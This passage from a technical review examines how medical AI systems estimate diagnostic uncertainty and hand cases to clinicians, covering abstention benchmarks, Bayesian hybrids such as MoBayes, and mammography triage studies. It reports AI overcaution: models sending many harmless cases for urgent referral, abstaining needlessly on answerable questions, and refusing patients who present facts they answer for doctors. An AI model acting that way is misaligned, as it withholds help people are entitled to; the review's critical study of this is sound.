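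The second version, from July 2026, has 200 cases and tests whether models leave a diagnosis to a human when they should. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each of 16 models rated its confidence from 0 to 4 and could reply "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

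The maximum of 2,000 points implies 10 per case. Suppose a model answers ten cases with full confidence and gets six right. It scores 60 − 40 = 20. A second model answers "I don't know" on four of the ten and answers the other six with full confidence, getting five right and one wrong. It scores 50 − 10 = 40, although it made fewer correct diagnoses. Answering with full confidence raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

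The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Someone who answered every case with full confidence would need to be right on about 75% of them to match the radiologists and 69% to match the model. Radiologists also appear to lose many points on these cases, so their score is not a near-perfect standard for the models.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, almost equal to the radiologists', but Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the main score, the handover index. This index combines the reliability of a model's own answers, the share of cases it answers and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. Accuracy counts correct diagnoses over all 200 cases, so a guess can only raise it. On the handover index, a wrong guess makes the model's answers less reliable and misses a chance to refer the case. The Decoder notes that Meta had nearly halved Muse Spark's rate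 of invented answers, mainly because the model declined to answer more often. That would help its handover score even if its diagnostic ability had not improved.

The laboratory reports that several models would have scored much better by abstaining more. The open and specifically medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. This agrees with the MedGemma result that medical training doesn't by itself teach a model when to abstain.

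The laboratory plans to add new models as they appear and has announced a full paper, which should let readers check how the handover index weights its parts. There appear to be no RadLE 2.0 results yet for models released since July, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Too much caution

Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) tests newer models on a related decision. The 20 models read summaries of the symptoms and histories of 900 synthetic patients and decided whether each patient needed urgent investigation or referral. This decision depends on the risk of serious illness, so a model can be completely certain of its diagnosis and still refer the patient.

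| Model | Serious cases missed | Harmless cases sent for urgent action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

The two newest models in the table miss about as many serious cases as GPT-5.2 but cause far fewer needless referrals. Their rate of needless referrals is still high for a clinic where serious illness is rare. If 50 of 1,000 patients were seriously ill, Claude Opus 5.5 would miss about one of them and send about 263 of the other 950 for urgent action.

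GPT-5.2 rarely requested assistance in CLEAR, yet here it referred two in five harmless cases. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that a referral here means naming a dangerous disease, which the model can do without indicating that it lacks an answer. A model's caution on one kind of question therefore doesn't reliably predict its caution on another.

These rates are probably better than they would be in practice. The company, which builds clinical software, left out cases where the correct handling was unclear from the summary. In its own audit, models gave more unsafe answers on those cases. AI models, including some of the ranked ones, also helped write the reference judgements the company used to check its scoring rules.

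A model may also withhold an answer for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) describes IatroBench, which collected 3,600 responses from six leading models to 60 clinical scenarios. The help a model gave depended on whether the person asking appeared to be a health professional, even when the clinical facts were the same. If a model answers a doctor but refuses a patient who presents the same facts, gaps in the record or in the model's knowledge can't explain the refusal. Safety training is a more likely cause. A hospital that counted such refusals as signs of uncertainty would send clinicians cases that the model could have answered.

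### Changing the prompt

One simple remedy is to show the model an example of a question it should decline. Sinha and McDonald added one to a prompt that already had two answerable examples. The question was about gallbladder stones, and the accompanying report described a patient who no longer had a gallbladder but did have a stone in the bile duct.

With this example, 12 of the 13 models abstained needlessly more often. Together the models withdrew 272 answers to answerable questions, and three quarters of those answers had been mostly right (an F1 of at least 0.5). They also gave a net 55 fewer false answers, with one model accounting for most of the reduction, so they lost nearly four mostly right answers for each false answer avoided. The example made the models more reluctant to answer but did not detectably help them identify their weak answers.

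Checking with other models worked better. Sinha and McDonald kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question, even if their answers differed. This cut the false-answer rate by 4 percentage points, or about six questions per model, with no detectable change in F1. The check can only withdraw answers, so if F1 really stayed the same, the lost answers must have lowered it about as much as the six correct abstentions raised it. That is a much better trade-off than with the example in the prompt, but the check requires running many models on every question.

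BODHI is a more elaborate prompt that takes the model through each case in two passes and can end in escalation. It needs no new training, so a hospital could try it with a rented model, though each case would take longer to run. The hospital should test it on cases with known diagnoses and count both the errors it escalates and the right answers it withdraws. It should also compare the results with those from escalating the same number of cases by confidence score, because almost any prompt that increases escalation will catch some errors.

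### Training on diagnostic criteria

Many diseases have published criteria, such as a list of findings that a patient must have before a doctor makes the diagnosis. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models with 70 billion parameters, which they call ConfiDx, to compare hospital notes with these criteria and recognise when the notes don't meet them. For example, a patient with chest pain and breathlessness may have had a heart attack or may have Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a heart condition with similar symptoms. If the notes contain no definite result from an angiogram, a scan of the heart's arteries, ConfiDx should give a likely diagnosis and also report that the evidence is insufficient.

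| Test notes | Uncertainty recognition before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Same source and diseases as the training notes | 0.057 (best model) | 0.594 to 0.658 |
| Diseases absent from the training notes | 0.046 (average) | 0.471 (average) |

The fine-tuned models averaged 0.497 on notes from another institution. On published case reports, the full-size DeepSeek-R1 and large commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 0.52, while ConfiDx scored between 0.80 and 0.90.

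The rate of needless flags has to be estimated from the reported scores. The score of 0.057 is probably the share of uncertain notes that the model recognised, because half of the hospital notes were uncertain and a score that low would be almost impossible if it counted correct decisions on all notes. Zhou and colleagues also report F1 scores, which here combine that share with the share of flags that were correct. On this reading, the best ConfiDx model's F1 of 0.709 implies that about 77% of its flags were correct and that it flagged about 20% of the notes that met the criteria. By the same calculation, the weakest version flagged about 25% of such notes.

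The estimate is much worse for diseases outside the training data. An average F1 of 0.497 implies that the models flagged about 47% of the uncertain notes and 42% of the clear ones, which is only slightly better than chance. The models seem to have learned the criteria for particular diseases more than a general ability to recognise missing evidence. A hospital would therefore need to train ConfiDx on each disease it wants to cover.

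Uncertain notes may also be less common in practice than in the test. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey in which 13.6% of American primary care visits had missing clinical information. If the same share of notes failed to meet the criteria, the best ConfiDx model would flag about 260 of every 1,000 patients, and about 170 of those flags would be needless.

A clinician also needs to know what is missing. The fine-tuned models' explanations of the uncertainty scored only 0.21 to 0.25 for accuracy, up from an average of 0.02. A clinician who receives a flag from ConfiDx should therefore check the criteria directly before ordering a test based on its explanation.

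## Combining Bayesian inference with a reasoning model

A diagnostic system that recognises missing evidence still has to work out how much each new finding should change the probability of disease. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer if the likelihoods are right. A developer can therefore leave the arithmetic to ordinary software and use the language model for what it does well, such as understanding a patient's description of pain. The benefit of this approach depends on how well language models update probabilities by themselves.

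### How well language models update probabilities unaided

In 2023 Rodman and colleagues compared GPT-4 with clinicians at estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as evidence that GPT-4 could improve on clinicians for some conditions but still fell short overall. Clinicians are a low standard for this task, since they did so badly on the problems in the first section. Gao and colleagues also tested two open models, which did no better than chance, and recommended pairing language models with separate modules for numerical reasoning.

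Kesmen and colleagues more recently tested GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, by having it interview simulated patients. One prompt asked it to reason step by step. Another asked it to state a probability for each leading diagnosis and update those probabilities with likelihood ratios after every answer. In their system, MoBayes, a separate program does the updating. Each column below covers 100 patients, and each cell gives selective accuracy and coverage, with their harmonic mean (the combined score) in brackets.

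| What does the updating | DDXPlus, first simulator | DDXPlus, second simulator | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, step-by-step prompt | 55%, 93% (69) | 63%, 19% (29) | 89%, 80% (84) |
| GPT-5.4-nano, Bayesian prompt | 62%, 92% (74) | 58%, 36% (45) | 77%, 82% (79) |
| MoBayes, with GPT-5.4-nano for language | 85%, 97% (90) | 87%, 93% (90) | 74%, 94% (83) |

DDXPlus contains synthetic patient records, and AgentClinic turns licensing-exam questions into simulated consultations. The Bayesian prompt raised the combined score in both DDXPlus tests but lowered it on AgentClinic. In the DDXPlus test with the second simulator, selective accuracy fell, so the gain came entirely from answering more patients. A model can write out a Bayesian calculation but start from poor likelihoods or multiply them incorrectly, and this test can't show which happened. A larger model might also follow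 the instruction better.

Researchers have tried three ways of dividing the work. In the first, the language model handles only the conversation, and a Bayesian program makes the diagnosis. In the second, the language model supplies probabilities or simulated patients, which a Bayesian procedure combines. In the third, a specialist model, such as an X-ray classifier, makes the predictions and passes its uncertainty to a language-model agent, which decides what to do next.

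### How MoBayes reaches a diagnosis

MoBayes gives the language model only the conversation. A consultation goes as follows:

1. Before any patient arrives, the program builds a table of priors and likelihoods, called the knowledge base. For DDXPlus, it counts how often each of 314 findings occurs with each of 49 diseases in about 1.03 million training records. It adds a small amount to every count, because a likelihood of zero would rule out a disease whatever the patient said later.
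2. The language model picks out the findings in the patient's opening complaint, and the program updates the probability of every disease.
3. The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, and the language model puts it into everyday words.
4. Simple pattern matching reads a clear "yes" or "no", and the language model classifies anything vaguer. Each answer gets a weight from 0.05 to 1 for how clear it was.
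5. The program updates the probabilities and asks again until it answers or abstains by the rule in the first section, with a warm-up of 12 questions.

The weights soften the update when a patient hedges. If c is the weight, the rule is

new probability ∝ old probability × (c × likelihood + 1 − c)

and the program then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose flu and a cold are equally probable, and fever occurs in 90% of patients with flu and 20% of those with a cold. A definite "yes" (c = 1) raises flu to 82%. "I think so" (c = 0.5) gives 0.95 for flu and 0.60 for a cold, which raises flu to only 61%.

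This formula discounts rare findings much more than common ones. If a finding occurs in 90% of patients with one disease and 9% of those with another, its likelihood ratio is 10, and a weight of 0.8 reduces that to 3.4. If the figures are 10% and 1%, the ratio is still 10, but the same weight reduces it to 1.35. This happens because a weight of 0.8 implies a 20% chance of recording the finding in a patient who doesn't have it, so most reports of a rare finding would be false positives. Kesmen and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, and they are right only if the program misreads answers at about the rate the weights imply.

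A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. With two equally probable diseases, the entropy is 1 bit. Asking about a finding that occurs in 90% of patients with one disease and 10% with the other leaves 0.47 bits whatever the answer, a gain of 0.53. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the gain is only 0.03. Entropy doesn't account for how serious each disease is, so a question that separates two harmless illnesses can score higher than one that would rule out a heart attack. A hospital could fix this by choosing the question expected to reduce the loss from the final decision most, using losses like those in the section on thresholds.

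The language model receives only the program's confidence level (low, medium or high), not the probabilities, and uses it to set the tone of its questions. A reasoning chain that favours pneumonia therefore can't inflate the probability of pneumonia, as it could in an ordinary reasoning model. A clinician can also read the prior, each recorded answer and the probability after it. This record is a more reliable account of how the system reached its diagnosis than a reasoning chain.

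### Results on simulated patients

MoBayes scored 90 in both DDXPlus tests, while the best earlier systems scored 74 with the first simulator and 72 with the second. Like MoBayes, all of the earlier systems except one specially trained model used GPT-5.4-nano. But on AgentClinic, MoBayes scored 83, the plain step-by-step prompt scored 84, and a version of MEDDxAgent, a system of cooperating language-model agents, scored 89. With 100 patients, the 95% confidence intervals for MEDDxAgent (84 to 94) and MoBayes (77 to 89) overlap, so the two may be equally good.

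Kesmen and colleagues also compared MoBayes with larger models used alone, on 50 patients per test. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite handling the language, MoBayes scored 86 and 91 on the two DDXPlus tests and 88 on AgentClinic. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 76, 77 and 80 on the same tests, in that order. On the first DDXPlus test, a consultation cost about 1.6 cents with MoBayes and 25 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

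MoBayes's performance still depended on the choice of language model, with scores ranging from 73 to 88 across six models on the first DDXPlus test. Kesmen and colleagues write that all six versions beat every model working alone on at least two of the three tests, but by their own figures the versions with Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B did so on only one.

MoBayes had its clearest advantage with difficult patients. When the simulated patients were distrustful and gave short answers, MoBayes and a model of the GPT-5.4 family working alone had nearly the same selective accuracy, 88% and 89%, but MoBayes answered 96% of cases and the other model only 36%. With confused patients who remembered poorly, MoBayes had higher selective accuracy (71% against 50%) and answered more cases (96% against 48%). An explicit running probability seems to help a system use partial answers that would otherwise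 lead it to abstain.

### Where the advantage comes from

A weakness of the DDXPlus tests is that the test patients, though new to MoBayes, came from the same synthetic data set as its knowledge base. MoBayes therefore had nearly the exact frequencies behind the test cases, which its rivals lacked and which a hospital would lack for its own patients. Kesmen and colleagues gave one rival the list of possible diseases, and it still scored only 55 and 21. Knowing the list therefore doesn't explain MoBayes's higher scores, but they could still be due to its knowledge of the frequencies.

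To answer this objection, Kesmen and colleagues replaced the counts with likelihoods from a large language model. GPT-5.4 listed the findings for 18 diseases and estimated how often each finding occurs. In a separate step, it supplied the probabilities for generating 50 test patients. The researchers repeated the procedure with Gemini 3.1. The table gives the combined scores.

| Model family | MoBayes with a small model | The same small model alone | The large model alone |
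|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83 | 48 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 78 | 75 | 83 |

The advantage over large models disappeared in this test. The paper concludes that MoBayes still outperforms the standalone system here, but the scores support only the more modest claim it makes elsewhere, that a cheap model with a Bayesian program can roughly match an expensive one. The program helped the small model a lot in one family and only slightly in the other.

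Even this test favoured MoBayes in one respect. Kesmen and colleagues generated each patient's findings independently, given the disease, so among patients with the same disease, those with a cough were no more or less likely to have a fever. MoBayes assumes this independence, but real patients' findings are often linked.

The large models working alone did better on common diseases and worse on rare ones. In the GPT-5.4 test, the large model scored 95 on common diseases and 75 on rare ones, against 83 and 84 for MoBayes. Kesmen and colleagues take this as evidence that a language model has the relevant knowledge but can't apply it consistently. The test's mix of cases could also explain the pattern. It drew about equally on all 18 diseases, so a model that favored common diseases, as a good doctor would, lost points. The large model's pattern of errors would do less damage in a clinic where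 most patients have common diseases.

A knowledge base also has to suit the patients. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 gave fairly similar likelihoods for the 45 findings they both listed, with a correlation of 0.93 and an average difference of 0.07. But most of these likelihoods are small, so a difference of 0.07 matters a great deal. Changing 0.02 to 0.09, for example, multiplies the evidence for a disease by 4.5. The two models also listed mostly different findings. When MoBayes used one model's knowledge base on patients from the other, its score fell from 83 to 69 in one case and from 78 to 61 in the other.

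MoBayes's high probabilities also became less reliable when it used the other model's knowledge base. With the matching knowledge base, it assigned a probability of at least 90% to its answer for 24 patients across the two families, and all 24 answers were right. With the other model's knowledge base, it also did so for 24 patients, but only 19 answers were right. A hospital should therefore test any elicited knowledge base on its own past cases before relying on the program's high probabilities.

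### The choice of threshold

Kesmen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest combined score on 50 cases and then reported the score on the same cases, which usually makes a result look better than it would on new patients. This made little difference on the main DDXPlus set, because with GPT-5.4-nano the best threshold (0.20) and a threshold of zero both scored 88. The more serious problem is that a system with a threshold of 0.20 hardly ever abstains, so the headline scores provide little evidence of whether MoBayes can identify its own errors.

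The combined score favors answering more cases, even at lower accuracy. A system that answers every case and gets 78% right scores 88, while one that answers half the cases and is always right scores 67. The results at other thresholds are more useful for deciding when to escalate.

| Threshold | GPT-5.4-nano: selective accuracy | Coverage | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: selective accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
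| 0.20 | 81% | 96% | 77% | 96% |
| 0.50 | 82% | 90% | 79% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 86% | 72% | 88% | 64% |
| 0.95 | 88% | 64% | 97% | 58% |

In the earlier example, an error costs 10 and a review by a perfect clinician costs 2. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a threshold of 0.20, MoBayes makes 11 errors and refers two patients, for a total cost of 114, which is more than the 100 it would cost to refer all 50 patients. With a threshold of 0.95, it makes one error and refers 21 patients, for a total cost of 52. The posterior can therefore support useful referral, but at a threshold far from the one used for the headline score.

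MoBayes's probabilities were also somewhat too high. When it gave one disease a probability of at least 95%, it was right for 83% to 97% of patients, depending on the language model. Each model had fewer than 35 such patients, so each model's percentage is rough.

Kesmen and colleagues classified 83 wrong diagnoses across the six versions. Sixteen came from a knowledge base that couldn't separate two diseases even with perfect information. In another 41, the system had recorded several symptoms that the patient didn't have, because either the language model misread an answer or the simulated patient made up a symptom. A language model restricted to conversation can therefore still cause wrong diagnoses, because the Bayesian calculation includes a misread answer as real evidence. A simple safeguard would be to show the patient the list of recorded symptoms before the program gives a diagnosis.

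### False certainty from assumed independence

MoBayes multiplies the likelihoods of successive findings as if they were independent among patients with the same disease. The second positive test in the first section showed the danger of this assumption, and a simpler example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 10%, and a patient has two findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. The findings are fully redundant, so anyone who has one also has the other.

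| Calculation | Odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Count the evidence once (correct) | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| Count both findings | 25 to 9 | 74% |

Counting redundant findings twice can change whether a clinician reviews the case. With the perfect reviewer in the section on costs, the system should escalate cases where the probability of illness is between 2% and 60%. A patient whose probability is 36% should therefore see a clinician, but if double counting raises it to 74%, the system answers "ill" without a review. Two redundant negative findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.2, should together lower the probability from 10% to 2.2%, which still calls for a review. Counting both lowers it to 0.4%, and the system would send the patient home.

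In a published MoBayes session, the program updated its probabilities twice on the same information. A patient with chest pain told the program that they smoked. Four questions later, it asked whether they were a former smoker who had since stopped. The earlier answer had already settled this, but the program updated its probabilities again. It ended with a 99.9% probability of a collapsed lung, which was the right diagnosis, so the repetition did no harm. Repeated updates could do harm when a patient describes one pain in several overlapping ways.

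Recalibration only partly corrects this. Suppose another patient has a single finding with a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability of illness to 53%. The patient with two redundant findings has a probability of only 36%, but the program estimates 74% and so ranks that patient higher. Temperature and Platt scaling keep patients in the same order, so they would not correct the ranking.

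A better remedy is to store how likely each finding is once another is known. If two findings are fully redundant, the second then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the posterior stays at 36%. Kesmen and colleagues note that MoBayes could use this approach, but the number of likelihoods to elicit grows with the square of the number of findings. The GPT-5.4 knowledge base has 160 findings and 18 diseases, so there are about 229,000 combinations of a disease and a pair of findings. A hospital could instead ask clinicians to group findings that obviously overlap, such as the smoking questions, and have the program count each group once.

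Diseases outside the knowledge base can also cause false certainty. Suppose the program lists two equally common diseases, and the patient has neither. If the findings have a probability of 1 in 1,000 under one disease and 1 in 100,000 under the other, the program assigns the first a probability of 99%, although the findings fit both badly. Kesmen and colleagues acknowledge that MoBayes can diagnose only listed diseases and suggest that abstention offers some protection. Abstention would not help in this example, because the posterior is far above any sensible threshold. A check on whether the findings are plausible under any listed disease would catch the error.

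Some systems keep the language model out of the diagnosis but produce only a ranking score, not a posterior probability. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts symptoms and a rule-based program ranks the diseases. The program multiplies each disease's prevalence by how strongly the rules for that disease apply. On a public set of symptom descriptions, the system's first choice was right 44.8% of the time, against 39.0% for GPT-4o. But the strength of a rule is not the chance that a patient with the disease would have these symptoms, so the 72% that the system gives to angina in one example doesn't mean a 72% chance of angina.

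### Language models as the source of the probabilities

BED-LLM needs no knowledge base because the language model supplies the probabilities during the consultation. As Kesmen and colleagues describe it, the method derives a posterior from the model's own predictions and then asks the question with the highest expected information gain. It can therefore ask open-ended questions about any disease the model has learned about. But if the model's predictions are overconfident, both the posterior and the choice of question will be worse.

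Kesmen and colleagues tested Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method related to BED-LLM, but not BED-LLM itself. Uncertainty of Thoughts chooses yes-or-no questions using the model's own estimates of how the patient will answer. It scored 44 and 10 on the DDXPlus tests and 56 on AgentClinic. The method makes no progress when a patient answers "I don't know", which the second DDXPlus simulator does often, so these scores are weak evidence against the general approach.

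Another option is to have the language model write imaginary patients. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, use approximate Bayesian computation, a technique for problems in which simulating data is easy but calculating a likelihood is not. A language model can't reliably state the probability that someone with mouth cancer would produce a particular description, but it can write descriptions of people with mouth cancer. The method then works as follows:

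1. Draw a diagnosis from the prior and have the language model write a case with that diagnosis.
2. Convert the imaginary case and the real one into embeddings and measure how far apart they are.
3. Keep the diagnosis if the distance is within a tolerance.
4. Repeat many times while tightening the tolerance. The shares of the diagnoses that remain are the posterior.

Suppose the model writes 100 imaginary cases each of mouth cancer, a mucocele (a harmless cyst) and an inflamed tongue, and 40, 8 and 2 of them, respectively, are close enough to the real case. With equal priors, the posterior probabilities are 80%, 16% and 4%. If a clinician knows that mucoceles make up 80% of such patients and the other two 10% each, weighting the counts by these priors gives 4, 6.4 and 0.2, and the posterior probabilities become 38%, 60% and 2%. Each imaginary case contains all its findings together, so the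 method doesn't need to assume that the findings are independent. It does depend on whether the distance between embeddings reflects the details that matter to a doctor.

Sharma and colleagues tested this on published case reports in seven categories, using six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | Error rate at 80% coverage |
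|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Bayesian computation | 96.0% | 0.92 | 0.6% |
| Token probability | 46.4% | 0.76 | 47.9% |
| Agreement between repeated runs | 76.7% | 0.58 | 21.1% |

Most of these very large gains may come from the embeddings, which a separate commercial model produced. Sharma and colleagues checked this with a much simpler classifier that compares a case with the average embedding of each category. After temperature scaling on labelled cases, it was 96.4% accurate with an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.017 for the full method with the Mistral language model. It was also slightly better at distinguishing errors from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.92. The simple classifier is therefore the better starting point for a hospital with labelled cases.

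The Bayesian method remains useful where there are no labelled cases, as with a new set of diagnoses, or where a clinician wants to set the prior. Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong prior on 300 written cases of three mouth conditions. They assigned 71% to a wrong diagnosis and 14% to the right one. After the update, the average probability of the right diagnosis was 94%, and accuracy was 97%. The accuracy of a variant that works with mixtures of diagnoses fell to 19% under the same prior. The cases were unusually clear, since an oral pathologist had checked that each contained the necessary diagnostic features. A wrong prior would distort the result more if the note were vague.

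The method also responded sensibly to patients whose conditions were not on its list of diagnoses. Given complaints such as migraine in a test with six unrelated diagnoses, it spread the posterior almost evenly, with about 2.5 bits of entropy out of a possible 2.58. A threshold would send such patients to a clinician. A threshold is less useful when the language model and the embeddings share a mistake. Every error on the mouth conditions was a missed cancer, the worst mistake the system could make. The method called these cancers mucoceles with an average probability of 89%, and a threshold of 80% would fail to refer most of these patients.

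Running the simulations takes roughly 15 to 25 seconds per patient. A small network trained to approximate the result needs about 0.15 seconds, but its prior is fixed during training, so a clinician can't change the prior for an individual patient. The main tests also sent each case to a commercial embedding service, which many hospitals couldn't do with real records. With a local replacement, accuracy on the mouth conditions was 81.3%.

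### A specialist model and a reasoning agent

Language models are generally worse at reading X-rays than a classifier trained for the purpose, so a hospital may prefer to use a classifier to read the image and a language-model agent to decide what to do with the result. The agent then needs information about when the classifier is likely to be wrong. Hauke and colleagues tested how best to provide this information, using the Aachen chest X-ray classifier whose uncertainty estimates come from Monte Carlo dropout.

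A GPT-5.1 agent handled each of 500 X-ray cases under four conditions. Every case came with predictions for eight findings, which the agent received either alone or with their uncertainty. Each version was given either as raw numbers or as a binary flag that marked each finding as "elevated risk" or "normal". For each finding, the agent had to accept the classifier's prediction or escalate, for example by ordering a CT scan or a second reading by a radiologist.

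The table compares raw numbers with the flag when both include the uncertainty. Hauke and colleagues call a finding unreliable if its uncertainty is above the median.

| | Raw numbers | Binary flag |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the classifier's errors that the agent escalated | 63% | 79% |
| Unreliable findings escalated | 66% | 84% |
| Confident misdiagnoses on unreliable findings | 8.5% | 2.7% |

A confident misdiagnosis is a prediction that the agent accepted but that disagreed with the radiologist's label. For every 100 unreliable findings, the flag led to 18 more escalations and about six fewer confident misdiagnoses, or about three extra escalations per misdiagnosis avoided. That trade-off is reasonable when the finding is serious. The flag had little effect on either number for reliable findings.

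Much of the fall in misdiagnoses came from the agent accepting fewer predictions. If the percentages are shares of all unreliable findings, as they appear to be, the agent accepted 34% of them when given raw numbers and 16% when given the flag. Escalating the extra cases at random would have reduced misdiagnoses from 8.5% to about 4.0%, so better selection accounts for only the remaining drop to 2.7%. With the flag, about a sixth of the unreliable predictions the agent accepted were wrong.

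Hauke and colleagues conclude that the agent had the same information in both forms and failed to interpret the raw numbers, but the flag contained some information that the raw numbers lacked. The researchers produced the flag by fitting a small model to 34,860 validation X-rays with known labels, so it reflected how often predictions with a given uncertainty had been wrong. The raw numbers came only with the lowest, 75th-percentile and highest uncertainty for each finding. A fairer comparison would also give the agent a calibrated probability of error, such as "30% of predictions like this are wrong".

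The format helped even without the dropout uncertainty. When the flag came from the predictions alone, the agent caught 11 percentage points more of the classifier's errors than it did with raw predictions. A hospital that can't run its classifier 30 times per image could still get a useful part of the benefit.

With either flag, the agent caught errors about as well as the flagging model, which suggests it mostly followed the flag. A few lines of code that escalated every flagged finding would probably have done as well. The agent could still be useful for choosing between a CT scan and a second reading, but the study didn't score those choices. It also ran entirely in software, with GPT-5.1 writing the clinicians' requests, so no clinician handled the escalated cases. Half the findings were unreliable by definition, and escalating 84% of those would give clinicians more than three findings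 to check per X-ray on average, although one radiologist could check several at once.

An agent can also receive uncertainty estimates from other language models. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent must collect eight details about a symptom, such as its onset and severity, before five runs of a diagnosing agent each propose diagnoses. If the semantic entropy of the proposals is above 0.5, the system marks the case as uncertain for a supervising agent, which can send the diagnosis back up to three times. On 150 simulated cases, accuracy was 49.3%, against 38.0% for a single run without these checks. But the gain doesn't show that the uncertainty check worked, because a case counted as correct if any proposed diagnosis matched, and five runs have more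 chances to match than one.

The check can give the highest uncertainty score even when the runs agree completely. Srivastava and colleagues pool all the diagnoses from the five runs, calculate the entropy and divide it by its maximum. If every run names the same three diseases, each makes up a third of the pool and the score is 1. The score is 0 only if every run names the same single disease. Comparing only the leading diagnosis from each run would fix this. Sending uncertain cases to a clinician would avoid relying on a supervising agent that may share the same errors.

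## Evidence from clinical validation studies

Researchers tested the combined systems described in the previous section on simulated patients, published cases and stored X-rays, so no patient's treatment depended on whether a flag was right. Most diagnostic models never get past that stage. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, an editorial on sepsis software, adds that even among models that have reached randomised trials, few have meaningfully benefited patients.

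Studies on real patients differ in what they can show about a flag:

| Study design | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective simulation on real records | How accurate the model and the recorded clinicians would have been together | How clinicians behave once software changes which cases they see |
| Silent prospective running, with results hidden from staff | Whether the model copes with live, incomplete data | Any effect on care |
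| Live before-and-after comparison | Whether outcomes changed once staff used the system | Whether something else changed at the same time |
| Randomised trial | Whether the system as a whole caused the change | Which part of the system caused it |

A system that flags cases consists of a model, a rule for escalating cases and the staff who respond. Even a randomised trial of the whole system can show a benefit when the flags contributed nothing to it.

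### Dutch mammograms and a confidence rule

The largest retrospective test of a separate uncertainty score comes from breast screening in Utrecht. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center published it in *Radiology* in August 2025, and RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) summarises it. They used 41,469 mammograms taken from 15,522 women between 2003 and 2018. These included 332 cancers found by screening and 34 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result.

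The model came from ScreenPoint Medical, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. For each exam, it estimates the probability of malignancy and how uncertain that probability is. Two radiologists read the exam as usual if the uncertainty is high; otherwise, the model's output alone determines whether the woman is recalled for more tests. Verboom and colleagues compared several uncertainty measures, set the thresholds using data from half the women and tested the rule on the other half.

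| Test half | Hybrid reading | Double reading by radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled, per 1,000 exams | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 exams | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Radiologists' reading load | 61.9% | 100% |

(The 332 cancers in the whole data set would make 8.0 per 1,000, so the published detection rates must rest on a somewhat different count.)

The totals are similar partly because the hybrid rule used the radiologists' own recorded decisions in 62% of exams, so the two columns could differ only in the remaining 38%. On those exams, where the model was certain, its AUROC for disease was 0.96, against 0.87 on the exams it was uncertain about. Cancer was about as common in the certain group (9.8 per 1,000) as in the uncertain group (8.6), so the model was not certain only about healthy women. RSNA reports that the model's sensitivity was 85.4% when it was certain, close to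 the 88.9% of double reading. The hybrid rule would have missed only one screen-detected cancer because the model was certain but wrong. It was an early cancer in a 52-year-old woman, and the two radiologists had disagreed about it.

Interval cancers are the best check on what a screening programme misses, but the test half contained only about 17 of them. A rule that changed that number by a third would have added or removed about six cases, a difference that chance could easily produce. The study was therefore too small to show whether hybrid reading would lead to more cancers being diagnosed between screening rounds.

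The study by Verboom and colleagues also provides less support for a separate uncertainty estimate than its headline suggests. They chose to measure uncertainty as the entropy of the model's average probability for the most suspicious region. The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction depends only on how close the probability is to 50% (see the section on Bayesian estimates), so calling low-entropy exams "certain" is the same as setting a low and a high threshold on that average. Three example exams in the release fit this reading. Their malignancy scores were 30, 40 and 44, and their uncertainties were 0.57, 0.86 and 0.98, respectively. The average for one region may still be a better guide to certainty than the model's overall score, which Verboom calls unreliable for that purpose.

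A fair comparison would route the same exams by cancer risk alone. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (2022) reports the nearest available test, a simulation on 122,969 Norwegian exams in which software rated each exam's suspicion from 1 to 10. Treating scores of 1 to 5 as normal and double-reading the rest halved the reading volume. Recalls fell from 3.2% to 2.6% and detected cancers from 0.61% to 0.60%. The loss of about 0.1 cancers per 1,000 women matches the one in Utrecht, and the saving in work is larger. Because the software, the women and the thresholds all differed, this doesn't prove that a risk score does as well, though the Dutch result doesn't show that it does worse.

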